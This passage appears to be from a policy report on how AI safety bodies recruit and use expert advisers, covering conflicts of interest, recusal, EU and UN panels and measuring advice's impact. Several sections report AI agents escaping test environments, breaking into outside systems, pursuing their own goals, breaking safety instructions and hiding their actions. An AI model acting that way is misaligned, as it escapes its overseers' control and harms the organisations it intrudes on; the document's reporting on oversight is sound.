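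The auditors identified 206 people who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President. That office did not respond to requests for their disclosures, and 10 agencies provided nothing or did not reply in time. Nine other agencies gave information on 64 of the 206 and reported that 38 had filed disclosures there. Some of the remaining 26 were on loan from other agencies, which should have collected the forms.

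The auditors could account for filings by 38 of 206 people, or about 18%. The failure GAO documented was that much of the government would not, or could not, show auditors its records. The auditors did not find that the other 168 people had failed to file, and some of them may not have had to. They also did not establish that anyone had acted on a conflict.

The Office of Government Ethics provided little backup, telling the auditors that it had not reviewed an ethics programme in the Executive Office since 2023. An AI safety institute can avoid this by keeping a dated file for each adviser, containing the declaration, the decision on each tie and the name of the person who made it. It should also send a copy to its parent department, so that an outside check doesn't depend on the institute's cooperation.

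### Strict exclusion or access to the best-informed people

Strict exclusion is simple and easy to check. An institute that appoints nobody with a current company job or contract has fewer recusals to arrange, and its critics have less to attack. In drug regulation, members tied only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for it, which also supports caution when advisers judge one company's product.

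An institute loses more by excluding candidates with company ties when few people know the subject. If it needs a statistician and has 40 suitable candidates, half of whom have such ties, it can still choose from the other 20. But if only four people outside the companies understand a new way of defeating a model's safeguards, and half of them have ties, only two are left, and both may be busy.

The European Commission filled all 60 places on its panel despite the ban in Article 10. This is good evidence that a large panel can manage without company employees, but it doesn't show whether the excluded people would have given better advice. The Commission could search across 30 countries and beyond, which a small national institute may not have the time or staff to do.

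Company employees know things that outsiders don't, such as which safety tests engineers find useful and which they can pass without making the model any safer. But their duty of confidentiality may prevent them from sharing the most valuable details. Admitting them to a panel therefore brings in less inside knowledge than their job titles suggest, but still gives their employers a say in its conclusions.

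An institute can get much of that knowledge by questioning company staff as witnesses. On the EU panel, if at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies and other interested groups. The European Commission's rules require the secretariat to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Company staff can explain how they test a model, and the members can then discuss it without them.

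An institute could also take written comments from companies. Their staff could point out factual errors in a draft, under their own names, and the independent members would decide what to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar division for the UN panel's annual report, in which a committee of experts would draft the report and a separate advisory council would have a chance to review it.

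Strict exclusion is the better rule for anyone who chairs a panel or judges a particular company's model. For general questions, such as how many participants a test needs, exclusion would do more harm than good, and publishing the tie is usually enough. If the only person who understands an urgent problem has a serious tie, the institute could grant a written conflict waiver for that one question. It should publish the reasons and ask an adviser without the tie to review the answer.

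### A professor with three ties

Suppose an institute wants advice from a professor of computer security for five days a year. The professor owns £20,000 of shares in Company A, which builds large AI models. A rival, Company B, gives the professor's laboratory computing worth £150,000 a year and can withdraw it at a month's notice. The laboratory also has a £300,000 grant from the institute with 14 months left. The institute is considering the professor for three tasks.

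| Task | Most important tie | How it could bend the advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise the plan for a test of cyber-attack skills, which the institute will use on every company's models | Free computing from B | The professor may avoid suggesting a test that B's models would fail | Take part, with all three ties public |
| Judge whether A's unreleased model has adequate safeguards | Shares in A, and free computing from B | The shares favour a good result for A, and the computing favours a bad one | Recuse |
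| Advise on which research the institute should fund next year | The institute's grant | The professor may favour the laboratory's own subject | Give written evidence, then recuse |

The professor can still review the test plan, but the institute should take care because of the professor's ties. The test will apply to A, B and their competitors, so a small change in the plan is unlikely to affect the value of A's shares much. The grant could make the professor less willing to criticize the institute's work, so the institute should get a second review from someone with no company ties and no grant from the institute.

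The safeguards task is different because the result could delay A's product. The professor might offer to sell the shares, but this would remove only one of the two serious ties. The laboratory would still depend on B, and the professor would see the secrets of B's rival. GAO gives a similar example of a special government employee who works for a company competing for federal contracts and who would get access to sensitive data on its competitors. That person may have to leave the company before doing the government job, unless an exemption or waiver applies. To make the professor suitable, the institute would have to replace B's computing at £150,000 a year, which is far too much to spend for a day or two of advice.

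The institute also can't assume that the shares and the computing cancel out. The professor might care far more about the laboratory than about £20,000, or might not have thought about the computing at all. The institute can't measure either influence, so it should choose another adviser for this task.

The funding task calls for both written input and recusal. The professor knows from experience whether the institute's grants are large enough and whether its reporting rules waste time. The institute can ask for those views in writing, as it would from any other grant holder. The professor should stay out of the discussion of priorities and should not see the draft call for applications, because either would give the laboratory an advantage if it applied.

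The same professor would get different treatment elsewhere. If the computing agreement were a contract between B and the professor personally, and the Commission thought it could affect the professor's independence, they could not serve on the EU panel at all. The UN panel could admit the professor, since it has admitted people who work for AI companies. In the United States, a special government employee who owned the shares would risk prosecution for advising on A's safeguards without an exemption or a waiver. The funding task could also be a problem there, because the professor's university might gain from the grants.

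The institute then has to decide whether the appointment is still worth making. If it planned to use three of the professor's five days on test plans and one on each of the other two tasks, it would still get three useful days and some written evidence, which is enough to justify the appointment. If it wanted the professor mainly to judge companies' models, it should not appoint them, because they would be recused for most of the term.

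For this professor, the best response is a narrower remit from the start, so that nobody has to remember to arrange each recusal. The public register could carry an entry like this:

> The adviser owns shares in Company A (£10,000 to £50,000) and has a research grant from the institute (£300,000 in total, with 14 months remaining), and the adviser's laboratory receives free computing from Company B (£100,000 to £250,000 a year). The adviser reviews only general test methods and receives no papers on any company's unreleased model or on the institute's research funding. The department's ethics official approved these terms on 5 January and will review them after six months, or within a week of any change in the adviser's ties.

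## Getting the advice into policy and judging its effect

Advice has no effect unless someone who can still change the plan reads it. Officials are mostly responsible for getting it to that person, and their work starts before they contact any adviser.

### From a question to a decision

Suppose a minister has to decide by the end of March whether to ask AI companies to test their agents only on computers with no internet connection. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running software. The advice could reach the minister like this:

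1. An official frames the question. "How worried should we be about agents?" invites an essay. "Would this rule have stopped the escapes of summer 2026, and which useful tests would it prevent?" has an answer that could change the decision. The official also gives the experts the date of the decision.
2. The secretariat picks three or four experts, including two who are likely to disagree. It checks their interests and sends them all the same papers.
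3. Each expert answers separately, stating how sure they are and what evidence would change their mind. They can then meet, but the secretariat keeps the separate answers.
4. The institute tells the experts within three weeks which points it accepts and which it rejects, with reasons.
5. Staff write the minister's brief. One expert, ideally the one who disagreed most, checks that the summary is fair.
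6. The minister weighs the advice against cost, law and relations with other countries, and decides. The official tells the experts the result.

Experts should give rough percentages, because readers understand words like "likely" very differently. Three experts might put the chance that the rule would have stopped the escapes at 70%, and a fourth at 20%. The average is 57.5%, which none of them believes. The minister should see the split and the reason for it, because the fourth expert may know of an escape route the rule doesn't close, which would matter far more than the average.

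The European Union publishes a similar process for advice on ethics. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* outlines five stages: a request or the advisers' own initiative, scoping, gathering knowledge, drafting, and delivery. A separate body gathers the knowledge, which leaves the advisers more time for their conclusions. Scoping is the stage most worth copying, because the secretariat uses it to define exactly what the Commission needs. But the outline has no separate stage for the Commission's reply, which is easy to forget once officials have the advice.

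### Where advice gets lost

Officials probably waste the most advice by asking too late. A team that sends out a finished draft on Thursday and wants comments by Monday can fix a sentence but can't act on an objection to the whole approach. The secretariat can ask each team which decisions it will face in the next six months and start with the hardest.

Advice can also be easy to accept but change nothing because it tells officials what they already know. Tech Policy Press argued that earlier EU expert groups had mixed results because their members were AI generalists, who were familiar with the policy debate but much less familiar with the newest technology.

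Advice also loses detail in summaries. An expert's ten pages become one page for a director and then three lines for a minister, and each person who shortens the text is likely to cut a caveat. If the official who asked the question changes jobs before the answer arrives, the successor may not know that anyone asked. A shared log of questions and answers solves this with little effort.

An adviser may notice a danger unrelated to the question they were asked. For example, someone checking the statistics in a test plan might see that the test itself could leak a dangerous method. The answer form should end with "What should we have asked?", and the secretariat should pass each reply to a named person.

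### What the state and the scientist gain

Appointing an outside scientist gives the state another source of early warning. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that AI companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A scientist who tests models, or has friends who do, might hear of an incident earlier.

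An unpaid scientist may have signed a company's confidentiality agreement, and nobody can expect a volunteer to keep watch every day. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a contractor can monitor continuously while unpaid advisers pass on what they happen to notice.

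Advisers bring contacts too. At least 10 of the 60 members of the EU's AI Act panel also contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Yoshua Bengio chaired it, two other panel members helped write it, one was a senior adviser, and six informally reviewed parts of it, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. An official in Brussels who needs a specialist in an unusual field can probably find one through these members within a day or two. But when the panel and the report agree, a minister may count the same scientists' opinion twice.

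Scientists learn what governments need by advising them. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office explained its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it wanted scientific input, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A researcher who learns that a regulator can't measure something has a good subject for the next project. Members could also propose topics for the panel, which gave them some influence over what the regulator studied.

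One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, has an even closer link because he is also Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Someone in both positions can quickly explain each side to the other, but may find it awkward to complain when officials ignore the panel.

Advisers who learn a regulator's priorities early have an advantage over other researchers, and AI companies would like to know those priorities too. An institute can share most of the benefit by publishing a list of the scientific questions it can't answer.

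### Alerts and information requests in the EU

The EU panel can make the AI Office take a decision by sending it a qualified alert, whereas most advisers cannot make anyone act on their warnings. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

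The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. Under the European Commission's rules, the Office must inform the AI Board before it acts. The secretariat picks a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

An alert needs 31 votes, which is a majority of all the members, not just of those who vote. That is 69% of the votes if 45 members vote, and 89% if only 35 do. So a busy volunteer who misses the email in effect votes no. The panel's rules of procedure also have to cover voting by silence, under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, that volunteer would in effect vote yes. For something as serious as an alert, the secretariat should telephone the members who haven't answered.

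A request for a company's documents needs the backing of 20 members, fewer than the 31 needed for an alert. The lower threshold makes sense because members should be able to look at evidence before they accuse anyone. But only a rapporteur, a member officials have appointed for a task, can make the request, and the rules don't clearly provide one for members who start an alert themselves. Those members may therefore have to win votes using only public evidence, while the company holds the documents that would settle the question. The AI Office could fix this by appointing a rapporteur whenever, say, five members tell it they are preparing an alert.

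The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses an information request, but not when it closes an alert, so it could dismiss a warning from 31 scientists without explaining why. The secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from secrets, but the rules don't mention publishing alerts. The panel can add its own procedures for alerts, and it should try to add one that requires a written reply from the AI Office. It would need the agreement of the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run.

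Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained full powers to investigate AI models a year later. The Commission didn't announce the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

None of the Commission's notices about the panel up to 25 November 2026 mentions an alert. The AI Office can now demand information without an alert, so alerts matter mainly for dangers that officials have missed or would prefer not to address.

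### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

Two incidents led the EU to question AI companies that autumn. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and used its formal powers.

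Virkkunen called the panel together on 9 October to discuss such losses of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help improve themselves. She mentioned incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Punto Informatico also reported that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice when it sent its first requests for information. This seems doubtful because the AI Office had already sent them by 9 October, when, as Constantin noted, Virkkunen described them in her opening remarks. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Members could have advised on them over the summer, but the Commission doesn't claim this.

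The Commission does credit the panel with contributing to the next set of questions. ECO's report dates these to Friday 6 November, four weeks after the meeting. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

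Four weeks is quick for a panel of 60, and this is the best evidence so far that officials use its advice. But the Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel. Any competent official would have asked how many escapes there had been and whether they affected Europe. The scientists may have contributed more to the questions about risk assessment, which require some idea of what a good assessment looks like.

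On 18 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh told member states at the AI Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later, the panel met in person for the first time. Members heard what the AI Office had done and began to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Reporting back to members like this is easy to arrange, and volunteers tend to lose interest if they hear nothing for months.

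The advice could still fail for legal reasons. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The panel can help establish what a model did, but courts may have to decide whether the AI Office can act on it. Virkkunen said information requests were the first step and formal investigations could follow.

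### How fast the UN panel worked

The same breach gave the United Nations' unpaid panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its first urgent job. The panel published a thematic brief on the breach on 21 September 2026 (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026). dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, partly through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose.

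The panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If that is right, better cybersecurity may not be enough, because later agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

dpa-AFX dates the hack to between May and July, so the brief came out roughly 7 to 12 weeks after it ended. That is impressive for 40 people from all regions who had first met in March. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over a cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the similar body on biodiversity takes three.

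The panel saved time because the UN doesn't review or approve its findings, and because the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The drawback was that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The panel also had a secretariat that could provide substantive help on request, so members may not have done all the work themselves.

Paid staff with access to a model can work much faster than unpaid experts. Britain's AI Security Institute responded to Anthropic's Mythos model within six days by publishing tests of its cyber capabilities, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Unpaid experts can explain an incident a couple of months later, but a government can't rely on them to help contain one.

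It is harder to tell whether the brief changed any policy. António Guterres supported it the day it appeared and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. That day, 22 countries also declared that AI must stay under human direction and control, but their diplomats had presumably agreed on most of the text beforehand, so the declaration is weak evidence that the brief had any influence. The panel did time the brief well, since world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

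The panel's press release stated that the brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also included the remark that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". dpa-AFX used that word in its opening sentence and left out the caveat. Scientists could make such omissions less likely by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the most quotable claim.

### Dividing the work between writers and advisers

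The *International AI Safety Report* needs less from each adviser because other people do the drafting. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 30 writers, including Bengio as chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Bengio and colleagues describe this process:

1. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists review early versions.
2. The writers combine the chapters into one draft.
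3. Three groups review it: a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society.
4. The writers consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

A 14-person secretariat supported the writing team, with nine people from the AI Security Institute and five from Mila. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. The governments' nominees gave only technical feedback, so they could point out errors but could not veto content because it was inconvenient.

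An institute could use a small version of this for its own annual report. Two paid writers could spend three months on a draft, and eight advisers could each spend a day reviewing the chapters they know best. The institute would get expert criticism without asking any volunteer to write 20 pages.

The fourth step is the weak point, because writers can ignore a good comment. They should keep a list of the main objections, with a line on how they dealt with each, and send the list to the reviewers before publication. An adviser who still disagrees could then add a short signed note.

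### Early findings from a British pilot panel

The Government Digital Service's panel on responsible AI advises on how the British government uses AI, not on dangerous models, but any new panel could learn from it. In June 2026, just after the panel's second meeting, its chair described its first few months in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026). She identified three kinds of useful advice: comments on individual AI projects, advice to ministers on problems such as transparency and buying AI systems, and advice to the service's AI team on spreading good practice.

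Its most practical finding is that chatbots' answers to the public are hard to test, even when the system looks up official information first. Testing is harder still when public bodies have no collection of past questions with good and correct answers. Tennison argued that a warning not to trust the chatbot might be enough for a company but not for a public service, because people who follow wrong advice can come to harm. Departments could start collecting such questions and answers now, before they buy a chatbot.

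The panel has also advised the team behind Gov Voice, an AI service that several parts of government could reuse, and programmes exploring AI tutors for school pupils. It joined these projects early, when changes are still easy to make. Tennison didn't report any specific change a team had made as a result, but it would have been early to expect one.

Panel members give one to two hours a month, which comes to at most about 11 working days in total over the first three months. Divided among several projects, the ministers and the AI team, that time allows only brief comments. The panel plans an independent final report at the end of its first term. Other departments would find it useful to know which of the three kinds of advice was worth the time.

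### Eminent names as cover

A sceptic could argue that governments appoint famous scientists mainly to look responsible. A minister can announce the names, ignore the advice, and later defend a weak policy by saying that leading experts were involved. Unpaid advisers are especially convenient for this because they cost almost nothing.

The danger is greatest where advisers can't publish freely. Canada's AI safety group can't publish a report without the ministry's approval, and the British panel on children's lives online can't publish independent reports at all. An adviser can resign in protest, which would embarrass the minister but also end the adviser's influence.

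It helps if a panel states what its involvement doesn't mean. Tennison wrote that the digital service's panel is not a governance body and can't provide assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. The *International AI Safety Report* carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone in its writing or advisory groups. Readers might otherwise assume that its senior advisers, who include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed every page.

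Publication is a stronger safeguard. The institute could publish the advice when the minister announces the decision, or after six months if there is no decision. It would first remove company secrets and anything that could help an attacker. If it had to withhold any advice completely, it would still publish the date and subject.

Some officials will argue that publishing the advice would make advisers less frank and ministers less willing to ask awkward questions. That is a fair concern about early conversations, when people need to try out ideas that may be wrong, but a poor reason to withhold the final written advice, particularly if the minister has mentioned the advisers in public.

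The government should also have to reply in writing, within 60 days, to each main recommendation. The minister would remain free to reject a recommendation, but would have to do so openly and give a specific reason, such as the cost, the law or better evidence. "We note the panel's view" shouldn't count as a reply.

The UN's climate panel involves governments more closely. They help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, which makes the conclusions hard for them to disown. But this takes years, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder to get. For AI, it is probably better to publish the advice and require the government to respond.

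### Measuring whether the advice made a difference

An institute can judge its advisers with five simple measures if it records them from the first day, but each can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Each question, the team that asked it and the decision it was for | Teams may send trivial questions to look cooperative |
| Days used | Each adviser's hours, every three months | Long meetings use up days without producing advice |
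| Response time | Days from question to answer, and from answer to the institute's reply | Fast answers may be shallow |
| Advice adopted | What the team planned before the advice and what it did afterwards | Teams adopt easy advice most readily |
| Reasons for rejection | One specific sentence for each rejected point | Officials may reuse a stock phrase |

Adoption is the hardest to measure, because officials can easily credit advisers with decisions they would have made anyway. Before reading the advice, the official should write two lines on what the team would do without it. The secretariat can then compare those lines with the final decision. The AI Office could have done this in October by listing its own questions for OpenAI and Anthropic before it asked the panel for more.

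Suppose a panel of eight answers 24 questions in its first year and uses 30 of its 40 available days. The official who runs it spends half of a 220-day working year on it, bringing the total to 140 days of work. If the advice changed six plans, that is about 23 days per change. If one of those changes stopped four staff from spending ten weeks on a badly designed experiment, it alone saved 200 days, more than the panel and the official spent all year.

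A very high adoption rate may mean that the institute asks only about matters it has already decided. A very low rate could mean that the advice is poor or that officials are ignoring it, and the reasons they record help to tell which. If officials mostly write that they already knew the answer, the institute should look for advisers with different expertise. If they mostly write that the advice came too late, it should keep the advisers and ask them earlier.
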